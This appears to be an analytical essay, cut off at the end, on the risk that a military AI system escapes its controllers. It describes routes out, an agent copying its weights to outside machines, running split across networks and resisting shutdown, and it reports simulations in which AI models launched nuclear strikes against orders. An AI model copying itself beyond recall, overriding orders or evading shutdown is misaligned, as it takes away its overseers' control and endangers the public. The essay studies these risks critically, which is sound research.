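# The risk of an unrestricted AI system built by a military and released beyond its controllers' reach

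## What the scenario is and what would have to happen

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that an armed force or intelligence service could build a powerful AI system for war or espionage without many of the limits that a commercial developer would put on it. Copies of the system would then end up running on computers its makers do not control, and nobody would stop them before they did enormous harm. A "release" here means any event, deliberate or accidental, after which copies run where the makers cannot stop them.

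No such release is publicly known. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, found no public evidence that any state had even deployed a fully autonomous AI system for cyber operations. They regard such systems as an overlooked route to catastrophe. A government that had lost one would have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that no small escapes have happened, though a catastrophe would be harder to hide.

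### Four conditions

For the scenario to come about, four things all have to happen:

1. A state builds a capable AI system with few restrictions.
2. The system gets out, through deliberate release, spread beyond its intended target, theft or leak, or its own actions.
3. Copies survive outside, which means that they find machines to run on and outlast the attempts to remove them.
4. The harm reaches catastrophic scale.

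The chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the steps, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(out, if built) × P(survives, if out) × P(catastrophic harm, if it survives)

If each of the four steps had a 50 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. These numbers are only an illustration, because there is no track record from which to estimate the real ones for a military system. But since all four steps have to happen, evidence for one cannot substitute for evidence for another. For example, a laboratory demonstration that a model can copy itself is evidence about whether the system could survive, but not about whether any military would build it.

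The four steps are probably not independent. A state in a hurry to field a weapon may also rush the design of its containment, and the skills that would get a system out of a network would also help it keep running afterwards. Multiplying four small guessed probabilities as if they were independent will therefore give an estimate that is too low.

### Weights, hardware, agents and air gaps

A modern AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the file can run the model on suitable hardware, without the training data or the developer's permission. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a pack of cards.

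Running the model is harder than carrying it, because the weights have to sit in the fast memory of specialised chips. A model of that size needs roughly a full server of eight such chips, which data centres rent out by the hour. A traditional computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, may take up less space than a photograph and runs on ordinary office computers. A large model can't run on those computers, so someone, or the system itself, has to own, rent or hijack suitable hardware. Smaller models run on a good desktop machine but are generally less able.

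On its own, a model only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by software that passes the results back to the model so that it can choose the next step. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contrasts agents with tools such as hammers and toasters. A person uses a toaster, while an agent acts by itself in pursuit of an open-ended goal. The software around a commercial agent may run on a customer's laptop while the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, in which case the developer can stop the agent by closing the customer's account. The developer can no longer stop it this way once the weights are on somebody else's machines.

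An air gap physically separates a computer network from the internet. It blocks the obvious way out for the weights and for any agent running inside. But people still carry drives and laptops across air gaps, and some military jobs can't be done behind one. A system can sort satellite pictures in isolation, but one that attacks an enemy's networks has to connect to something outside at some point.

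### Four routes out

ChaosGPT, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe, is a toy version of *deliberate release*. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and set it up as an agent with instructions to destroy humanity and attain immortality. It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but it could not hack computers, plan far ahead or keep itself running. It was not strictly a release, because GPT-4's weights never left OpenAI's control and the company could have cut the agent off. In the military version, the weights would have to leave the controllers' systems. For example, a government facing defeat might send copies of its system into enemy networks with standing orders and no way to recall them.

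*Spread beyond the intended target* can happen without such desperation. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a hacker group, backed by a rogue state, that launches a highly adaptive virus at an enemy's financial system in retaliation for an earlier attack. The virus spreads through connected AI systems around the world into banking, health care and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and to essential services. Martin presents this as a story, but the Stuxnet worm did spread well beyond the Iranian nuclear plant its makers had targeted.

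*Theft or leak* is the most ordinary route. Yampolskiy (2015) pointed out in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* that hackers and intelligence agencies commonly get into unfinished software projects and alter or steal the code. Similarly, a contractor could carry a trained model's weights out on a drive, or a rival intelligence service could copy them over a network. This counts as a release even if the thief has full control of the system, because its makers can no longer stop it.

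*Departure by the system's own actions*, the version familiar from films, can happen without a rebellion. Suppose officers order an agent to keep an operation running whatever happens, and the agent, finding that its data centre is under attack, copies its weights to machines elsewhere as a backup. It has followed the order, and nobody told it not to leave. Yampolskiy also imagined a mixed case, in which hackers or campaigners for machine rights help an unsafe system escape from the laboratory where its developers were testing it.

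### What "unrestricted" can mean

The word runs together limits of very different kinds, and a system can lack one kind while keeping the rest.

Refusals and classifiers limit what a model will answer or do. A refusal is a trained tendency to decline certain requests. It is part of the weights, so any copy of the weights includes it until someone trains it away. A classifier is a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers. An operator can switch it off without changing the model, and someone who steals only the weights does not get the classifier.

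Contracts and laws limit what people may do with the system. A supplier's terms might forbid domestic mass surveillance or the use of the model in weapons that fire without human approval. Such terms can matter a great deal while the supplier and customer are still working together, but they don't change the software itself or restrain a foreign intelligence service that has stolen it.

Other restrictions limit the agent's autonomy and network access by setting which steps a person must approve, which tools it has, and which networks it can reach. Yampolskiy noted in 2015 that military drones kept a human in the loop for decisions to kill, but argued that armed forces could drop this practice whenever they liked because it was not technically necessary.

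This last kind of restriction probably matters most for whether a system gets out. A model that refuses nothing, but runs behind an air gap and needs an officer's approval for each step, is more tightly controlled than a commercial model that has all its refusals intact but runs unsupervised for a week with an open internet connection. Refusals matter more for what a copy will do once it is out and someone else controls it.

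A system that never refuses an order is, if anything, more obedient than one that sometimes does, because refusal is a form of disobedience. A commander may want refusals removed for that reason. Martin distinguishes misuse, where human decisions are the main cause of the catastrophe, from accident, where the AI works directly against its operators' decisions. An obedient system without refusals falls under misuse, because it will carry out even monstrous orders, whoever gives them.

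Loss of control is a separate matter from the absence of refusals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines it as a system diverging from its authorised constraints while its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. A system without refusals would reach that point only through some further step, such as a badly worded order or a flaw in training. Yampolskiy thought that an AI system would protect itself from modification or shutdown unless its designers had specifically built it not to. He may or may not be right, but a habit of declining rude or dangerous requests would not obviously prevent such behaviour. Training refusals away could link the two problems if it also changed a model's conduct in other respects, but only experiments can show whether it does.

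### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. Writers on the subject usually start from the range given by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Maas, Matteucci and Cooke quote them as saying that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, took the upper figures as the definition.

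Maas and colleagues wrote about military AI, where the gap is a problem because plausible scenarios may involve hundreds of thousands of deaths and it is unclear whether the toll would go higher. They set the threshold at one million deaths or more, within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. This threshold is the most useful one here because it is definite and was made for military cases. Oddly, though, it would exclude a collapse of the world's payment systems that cost 10 trillion dollars and killed few people, which Bostrom and Ćirković would count.

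Other authors use different thresholds for catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, now more than 800 million people, though not everyone affected would necessarily die.

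Official thresholds are far lower. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI, counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or severely injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, and that the British National Protective Security Authority describes harm as severe from 101 deaths upward. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes a threshold of about 1.4 billion dollars from an American assessment of national risks. An incident could therefore be catastrophic under New York law and still fall short of the Maas threshold by a factor of 20,000. The meaning of a claim that an AI system has caused, or could cause, "catastrophic harm" depends on which threshold the speaker is using.

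A catastrophe also does not have to end the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction, so that an argument for the plausible claim is not mistaken for an argument for the much stronger one. Even a recoverable catastrophe would go far beyond anything that has happened. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Russian military's 2015 attack on the Ukrainian power grid, which left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. That was serious sabotage by a capable state, but a released system would have to cause much greater disruption, for much longer and in several regions at once.

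### Where the idea comes from

Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy was, to his knowledge, the first systematic attempt to classify how an AI system could become dangerous. Its eight categories combine when the danger arises, before or after deployment, with its cause, which can be deliberate action, a mistake, the environment, or the system's own changes to itself. Military robots and cyber weapons belong to the category of systems made dangerous on purpose before deployment. Yampolskiy considered deliberate design the worst case, because a designer who means harm can build in all the other faults. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a large collection of published AI risks, used his taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification by cause.

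Yampolskiy's taxonomy fits the military scenario only partly. It classifies systems by how they become dangerous, but the scenario also depends on how the system escapes its controllers, so a weapon that a state builds on purpose and loses by mistake fits two categories. The military's intent also complicates the classification, because an army wants a system that is dangerous to its enemies, not to everyone. Yampolskiy wrote that telling a malevolent AI from "merely an incrementally more effective military weapon system" would become an important problem for safety research.

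In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) ask who might build a malevolent AI and what would help them. Their list of eleven possible makers starts with the military and then governments, followed by others including corporations, doomsday cults and AI safety researchers in need of funding. The two conditions they discuss at length are the absence of expert oversight and secret, closed-source development, which a group could protect in the name of national security. Both conditions fit a classified weapons programme fairly well. Pistono and Yampolskiy concede that openness also carries a risk, because publishing the code would let less skilled groups turn a safe system into a dangerous one. The paper relies on reasoning and doesn't present any cases.

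Meanwhile, military planners were considering autonomous software of their own. *Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018), which sets out a NATO reference architecture, proposed mobile agents that would covertly patrol military networks and destroy enemy malware. The agents were defensive and existed only as a design.

Hendrycks and colleagues shifted the emphasis from bad intentions to competition. They quote Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who predicted that, on more than one occasion, "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates". They argue that even leaders with no malicious aims might accept this risk to avoid defeat. Suppose that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back carries a 99 percent chance of losing a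 war that the leaders regard as a fight for survival. They may then rationally accept the 10 percent chance, even if it is a chance of human extinction. The percentages are invented, however, and the argument depends mostly on the 99 percent figure. A leader who thought that restraint would make defeat only slightly more likely would have much less reason to take the risk.

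## Theory: why a state might field a system it cannot fully control

Leaders do not have to be stupid or wicked to risk losing control of an AI system rather than risk losing a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competition between teams of AI developers, which also applies if the teams are states. In the model, competitors who all want to avoid a disaster still take large risks of causing one.

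### The race model

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number that measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.3 therefore has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster, no matter how careful the other teams were.

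Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, µ, equally likely. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When µ is small, a weak team can take the lead by doing so.

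Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Their reasoning is shortest when no team knows any capability, even its own. Suppose n teams have the same safety level s, and one lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en).

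The results for three states of knowledge are:

- **No team knows any capability.** Each chooses s = µ/(en), and P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety.
- **Each team knows only its own capability, x.** Writing k for en − e + 1, each chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1. P(disaster) = 1 − µn/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k, and kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.
- **Every team knows every capability.** The winner chooses s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e. Otherwise one adds (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) to that figure.

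Suppose two bitterly hostile states, with e = 1 and µ = 1, have capabilities of 0.8 (state A) and 0.5 (state B). If neither knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, A wins by 0.3 to 0, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If each knows only its own capability, A chooses 0.4 and B chooses 0.25, and A wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If both know everything, A lowers its safety to 0.3, because it then scores 0.5 and B could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent. A wins in all three cases, and B affects the outcome only by making A fear that it will lose.

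Other pairs of capabilities give other results. Averaged over all of them, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two states, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two states, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five states, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

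In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and adding teams usually increases it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If teams do know their own capability, also knowing each other's can be safer when enmity is low.

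These percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out a lot. Armstrong and colleagues mention that it could be extended to let enmity differ between pairs of teams, make the information imprecise, or have the race unfold over time. They also exclude enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's win. The model's assumption of a single finish line seems to me a bigger problem when applying it to armed forces.

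Armies usually field a series of improvements, none of them decisive, and it is seldom worth risking everyone's lives to avoid falling behind on one of them. The model also assumes that precautions reduce speed. If a state could make its system more controllable without making it slower or weaker, it would have no reason to skimp on precautions.

### Retaliation after the owner's death

A state in an arms race may accept poor control over a system in order to field it sooner. But a state may also want a weapon that works without its control. A threat to retaliate deters an attacker only if the attacker believes someone will be left to carry it out. An enemy that can kill the state's leaders and cut their communications in the first minutes of an attack may hope to escape retaliation. One response is to arrange for retaliation to go ahead without the leaders.

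The Soviet Union did this with a nuclear command system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials. According to him, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it allows the station to act on its own.
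2. Devices at the station watch for two things: a break in communications with the general staff, and nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If they register both, the station puts together a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away.
4. These rockets launch themselves and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, sending the order to fire directly to the nuclear missiles. Local crews do not have to do anything.

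On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket that had relayed the launch order to the second.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. In Blair's own version, a small team at the station carried out mechanical procedures, and The Independent reported in 1993 that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. A Pentagon contractor's interviews with former Soviet officials also conflict. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several officials said the automatic trigger had been in place, for use only in a crisis. But General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored such systems, judged them "too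 dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* relates a later account from a former officer who had helped to build Perimeter, who also described it as less than fully automatic.

A deterrent of this kind is hard to recall because it is meant to act when nobody is left to send a recall order. If it accepted a recall too easily, an attacker could forge the order or force a captured official to give it. The designers therefore have to make the weapon hard to stop in the situation where it is supposed to act. Leaders can leave it switched off before that situation arises, as the Soviet leaders apparently did in peacetime, but this does not make it easier to stop afterward.

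Two men familiar with Perimeter told *Wired* in 2009, in an article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, that the Soviets had built it partly to restrain themselves. Because retaliation was guaranteed, a leader who received an unclear warning of attack would not have to launch at once for fear of losing the chance. One of the men said that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". This would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, even though a hidden deterrent can't deter the enemy, a problem alluded to in the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009).

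A government that feared a first strike on its data centres could apply the same logic to AI and deliberately release a system in advance, placing copies on foreign networks with orders to attack if they lost contact with home. Perimeter is only partial evidence that a state would go so far, because its rockets stayed on Soviet territory, could not copy themselves and followed a fixed procedure. The United States dealt with the same fear by relying on people. Blair says that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. A state with officers it trusts may not need an AI system for this job.

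### Pressure from smaller wars

Most writing on AI and war concerns the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between smaller states. One of its hypotheses is that such wars increase the expected harm from losing control of advanced AI, and it suggests three ways this could happen.

War may lead a government to deploy a system before it is ready. Testing takes time and money, both scarce in a war, and a government that thinks it is losing may accept a system whose aims only roughly match the instructions it was given. A government at war may also give the system more information and power. If the fighting has killed, displaced or exhausted the people who used to run intelligence or logistics, AI is a tempting substitute, and there will be fewer people left to notice its mistakes.

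Finally, war may make a failure harder to find and stop. Kempkey and colleagues divide this difficulty into three problems. Outsiders may not know what is happening inside a conflict zone. If they see damage, they may not be able to tell that an AI system caused it. Even if they can tell, perhaps nobody has the access, legal authority or security on the ground to shut the system down. This last problem is the most relevant to release. If two militias are fighting over the data centre where a system runs, its makers may be unable to stop it even though it has not left that data centre.

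Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three main hypotheses. For the other two, on great-power war and terrorism, they broke the risk into factors and judged how war would affect each. They chose not to do that here because it would give a false impression of precision, and they treat the hypothesis as a priority for further work. The argument also depends on smaller states or armed groups acquiring AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. Such systems might reach them through openly published weights or an arms race, but Kempkey and colleagues do not forecast when.

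They raise good objections to their own hypothesis. AI could help a weak government keep better records and supervise its officials, and satellite pictures and other public information could make conflict zones easier to watch. They are also unsure whether small wars would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI will create anyway. Their evidence is mostly about the conditions for the hypothesis, such as the 61 conflicts involving a state that researchers counted in 2024, the most since the data begin in 1946. None of it shows a government at war deploying an AI system it knew it could not control.

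### Why commanders might refuse

A weapon that its owner can't control may hit the owner's troops or allies, and a commander can't plan an operation around it. It is also useless for making threats, because a state that wants to force an enemy to give way must credibly promise to stop the attack if the enemy complies. On this view, even a ruthless government has selfish reasons to insist on control, especially in wartime, when a malfunction could lose the war.

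Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that a government at war may become more cautious about new and unpredictable systems, because failure could be politically or militarily devastating. It may prefer to deploy reliable systems slowly.

The Soviet record provides some support. In a 1993 interview reported in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger for Dead Hand, with sensors for light, radiation and seismic shock. He said that the head of his institute and the Communist Party secretary responsible for military industry had approved the design, but that Marshal Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of a trusted general and nobody ever built it. If Surikov was right, a senior officer rejected a fully automatic system even during the cold war, when the country's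 survival was at stake.

The Soviet general staff also held back the unlock codes so that lower ranks could not launch missiles without permission. Burr and Savranskaya also report that if NATO troops were about to overrun a nuclear weapons site, the standing procedure was to destroy the weapons with special devices and mines "rather than use them". Theft of an AI system would be the same kind of loss, but destroying one copy of the system, unlike blowing up a warhead, may leave others.

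The argument's weakness is that commanders do not decide alone. Surikov's design got past an institute director and a Party secretary before a soldier stopped it. Burr and Savranskaya describe a Soviet arms industry powerful enough to deliver more weapons than the armed services asked for and to build new ones they did not want. In such a system, the caution of the people who would have to use a weapon may come too late or have too little influence.

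Commanders also have to know that a system is unreliable before they can reject it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which AI models took catastrophic actions without instruction and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. An officer who saw such a result in testing would have good reason to reject the system. The same officer would approve a system that behaved well in every test but went on to behave badly in the field. Some accident researchers also argue that complex systems can fail even when everyone follows the rules.

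The argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a state would knowingly field a disobedient weapon. It is much weaker against the possibility of hidden faults, and it does not rule out a system that keeps following its orders after its owners have lost the means to change them.

### A state project or a company project

If armed forces are likely to use powerful AI anyway, it may matter who builds it. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but private companies are driving the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that companies competing for first place may undervalue national interests.

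Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government should take charge of AI development before AI surpassed humans. He thought the companies guarded their secrets too poorly to keep them from Chinese spies, and that something so powerful belonged under a government chain of command. He also thought a secure project with a comfortable lead could give up some of that lead to work on safety.

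The last point fits the race model quite well. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead, and a state far enough ahead takes full precautions. But the model doesn't guarantee that the lead will last. If announcing an American project made China try harder, the gap could shrink and enmity could rise, and both changes would make the winner less careful.

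*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance as well as compete with it. They have reason to stop the project whether or not the rival can control its system, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it might let the rival dominate everyone else. They could covertly degrade the AI's training or, if necessary, physically attack the data centres. Knowing this, each power should hesitate to make such a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

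Hendrycks and colleagues do want governments involved in AI, and recommend that states track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and adopt AI-enabled weapons. They disagree with Aschenbrenner about whether one state can safely try to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, before everyone else. Putting the project under a company's name would not obviously help. Hendrycks and colleagues note that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects", and a rival that feared the result would have the same reason to sabotage a company's data centre as a government's.

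MAIM depends on rivals being able to see a dangerous project, reach it and damage it without starting a war. The three propose supporting this with clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres built far from cities, and some openness about what goes on inside them. This need for visibility is hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's plan, since the better a state hides and guards its project against spies, the less its rivals can tell about its progress. It is also hard to reconcile with the race model, in which knowing a rival's strength can make both sides more reckless. However, the model does not include sabotage, so it can't show whether the threat of sabotage would outweigh that recklessness.

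Compliance is also hard to check. Under a cold-war treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz write that nothing comparable exists for AI, because no accepted method can detect a system's harmful behaviour before it happens. Spies may well be able to find a huge data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether the model inside would shut down when ordered to.

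The threat of sabotage could make a release more likely. A government that expected attacks on its data centres would have good reason to keep copies of the weights in several places, much as nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines, and perhaps to let some copies run without central orders. Each extra copy would increase the risk that one is lost or stolen. This is speculation, but it follows from the same fear of a first strike that produced Perimeter.

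Neither side's argument settles who should build the system in the military scenario. Tighter state security would make theft less likely, at least if the government really is better at keeping secrets. But it would not prevent the government from releasing the system deliberately, and secrecy would keep out the independent experts whose absence worried Pistono and Yampolskiy. A company has more outsiders watching it but also more customers, and one of them may be an army that asks it to remove the system's limits.

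MAIM is aimed at large, visible bids for dominance. An armed force could take an existing model, train away its refusals and connect it to hacking tools without building a giant new data centre that rivals would notice. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some weapons could give a state sweeping advantages without upsetting the nuclear balance, and their examples include an AI-enabled cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively.

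## The argument that autonomous cyber agents are the most likely case

A cyberweapon like that would fit the release scenario more closely if it also planned its own attacks and could keep running without its operators. Dubber and Lazar call such a system a military AI cyber agent (MAICA). They do not put a probability on anyone losing control of one. They argue that states could build one from parts that already exist or nearly exist, long before anyone builds a superintelligence, and that it could do far more damage than an armed robot that went astray. Step by step, the argument is:

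1. A physical weapon that gets out of control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software does not.
2. States want weapons that threaten power, water and fuel supplies, and rivalry pushes them to field such weapons before they have finished testing them.
3. AI well short of superintelligence can do the work.
4. Once copies have spread over many networks, nobody can stop them by seizing one machine.
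5. Losing control of such an agent could therefore cause a catastrophe.

### How well the premises hold up

A rogue robot can kill only until it needs fuel, ammunition or repairs, so Dubber and Lazar compare losing control of one to an industrial accident. An agent in a computer network needs none of these and can copy itself, but it still depends on electricity and working chips. If it blacked out a whole region, it would also shut down its own copies there once backup generators ran out of diesel. Copies in other regions would keep running, so the argument still holds, but the limit matters most in the worst case, where power fails almost everywhere at once.

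They give two reasons why a state would aim an agent at civilian supplies. Cutting off supplies puts pressure on an enemy government, and an agent that retaliates by itself could serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would appeal most to smaller powers without nuclear weapons. Coercion only works if the attack can be called off, so only the dead hand gives a state a reason to build an agent it can't recall. But a dead hand deters enemies only if they believe it works, and showing them which weaknesses a cyber agent exploits would let them repair those weaknesses. Perimeter's missiles did not have this problem.

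The proposed design is a group of specialised AI models with a planning model that assigns their tasks. To show that it is feasible, Dubber and Lazar give examples of AI helping with each of the seven stages in a standard model of cyberattacks, from studying the target to achieving the final objective. However, many of the examples involve human hackers who used a chatbot to translate stolen documents or write malicious code, and then decided for themselves what to do next. Even if AI can carry out each stage separately, an operation that combines all seven may fail. If each stage succeeded 80 percent of the time and any failure ended the operation, the whole operation would succeed only about 21 percent of the time. An agent that could notice a failure and try again would do much better, but its ability to do so depends on the planning model.

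Dubber and Lazar concede that nobody had a reliable planning model in 2025. They call the autonomous pursuit of the final objective the weakest link, and no complete agent of this kind was publicly known. They thought a planner was plausible because AI agents were managing longer and longer tasks. The incidents of 2026, described in a later section, are better evidence of how far this has changed than anything available when they wrote.

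The argument depends mostly on the premise about copies. One copy in one data centre is as easy to destroy as one robot, but if there are copies in many countries, defenders have to find every one, since a single survivor could start again. Some may be in networks whose owners don't know what is running there. An agent might discover that copying itself helps it reach its goal, or its makers might build in the ability. Dubber and Lazar add that a model too large for one machine could run in parts on several, with spare copies of each part.

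Dubber and Lazar admit that a model split across many machines would be slow. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a pass through every part of the model in order. If the model is split across ten machines and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next, the messages alone add half a second per token, or more than eight minutes for a reply of 1,000 tokens. Splitting the model also makes it easier to stop, unless there are spare machines. If each of the ten machines works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be working at once only 60 percent of the time. Dubber and Lazar expect engineers to overcome such problems within a few years. Until then, an agent run this way might do harm slowly, but it could hardly attack at the "machine speed" they mention in their conclusion.

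The step from a surviving agent to a catastrophe has the least support. Dubber and Lazar use the American judge Richard Posner's definition of a catastrophe, an event of low or unknown probability that causes enormous losses, often not only of money. Posner put the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale, so an event could meet the definition with far fewer than a million deaths. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate how many people would die if an agent cut off power or water for a given time. Their damage figure, more than 14 billion dollars for the worms WannaCry and NotPetya together, is about a seven-hundredth of the 10 trillion in Bostrom and Ćirković's definition. They complain that AI safety researchers don't explain how a superintelligence with the wrong goals would cause large-scale damage, but they don't explain how a blackout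 would cause large numbers of deaths either.

Some of the remedies Dubber and Lazar propose would limit the harm a surviving agent could do. If staff can run a waterworks or power station by hand, and its networks are separate from one another, an agent might survive on the internet for years without causing mass deaths. Dubber and Lazar note that this advice is old and that operators often neglect it because of the cost.

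### Three objections

One objection is that AI agents may be too fragile to work for long without people. Models still mishandle unusual situations, and an enemy would create such situations on purpose. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield. Data travels in standard, labelled formats, so an agent does not have to work out from a blurred picture whether something is a tank. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world with no ability to adapt.

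This is a good reply about how an agent spreads, but a weaker one about what it does next. An agent can't tell from a message's label what a particular valve does in a particular waterworks, or whether a strange reading is a trap. The worms of 2017 are also an awkward example, since they were robust partly because they did so little that could go wrong. An experiment with an adaptive worm, described in a later section, is more relevant. Earlier in the paper, Dubber and Lazar also say that success in hacking competitions is a poor guide to the "messiness and complexity of cyberspace", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks are orderly. They accept that the objection keeps some force. Still, fragility isn't altogether reassuring, because a fragile agent could do harm by mistaking a hospital for a military target.

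Another objection is that a large model is too big to spread unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar answer by citing four data thefts, including the Anthem breach and the 2024 AT&T leak, in which hundreds of gigabytes left company networks without being detected in time. They add that an agent could keep full copies of the model only where there was spare computing power, and much smaller programs elsewhere.

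The thefts are good evidence that someone could move a 500-gigabyte model without being noticed in time. But stolen records only have to be stored, whereas a model has to run on expensive chips that somebody is paying for and may want to use. The thefts were also discovered eventually, and a released agent would have to stay hidden for as long as it operated. Keeping only a few full copies would make the agent harder to detect, but defenders would also have fewer machines to find, which weakens the premise that there would be too many copies to remove.

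The last objection is that states could ban such agents, much as they have restricted nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, code spreads more easily than uranium, and inspection would ruin the weapons by revealing the weaknesses they exploit. They also fear that a ban would make defenders complacent, though they offer no evidence for this.

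They are probably right about inspection. Their point about cheapness is less convincing, because they expect well-resourced states to be the first to build the more resilient, distributed kind of agent. A ban that restrained the few governments able to build the most capable agents could be useful even if it didn't stop every criminal. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that states and activists have slowed or limited several weapons, including blinding lasers and radiological weapons, often more successfully than people first expected. States might also agree to a narrower limit, such as not building agents that copy themselves beyond recall, since their own commanders have reasons to want control.

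### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues are more worried about a different military danger. They first consider whether swarms of autonomous drones could kill a million people across several world regions, and conclude that this is unlikely in the near term.

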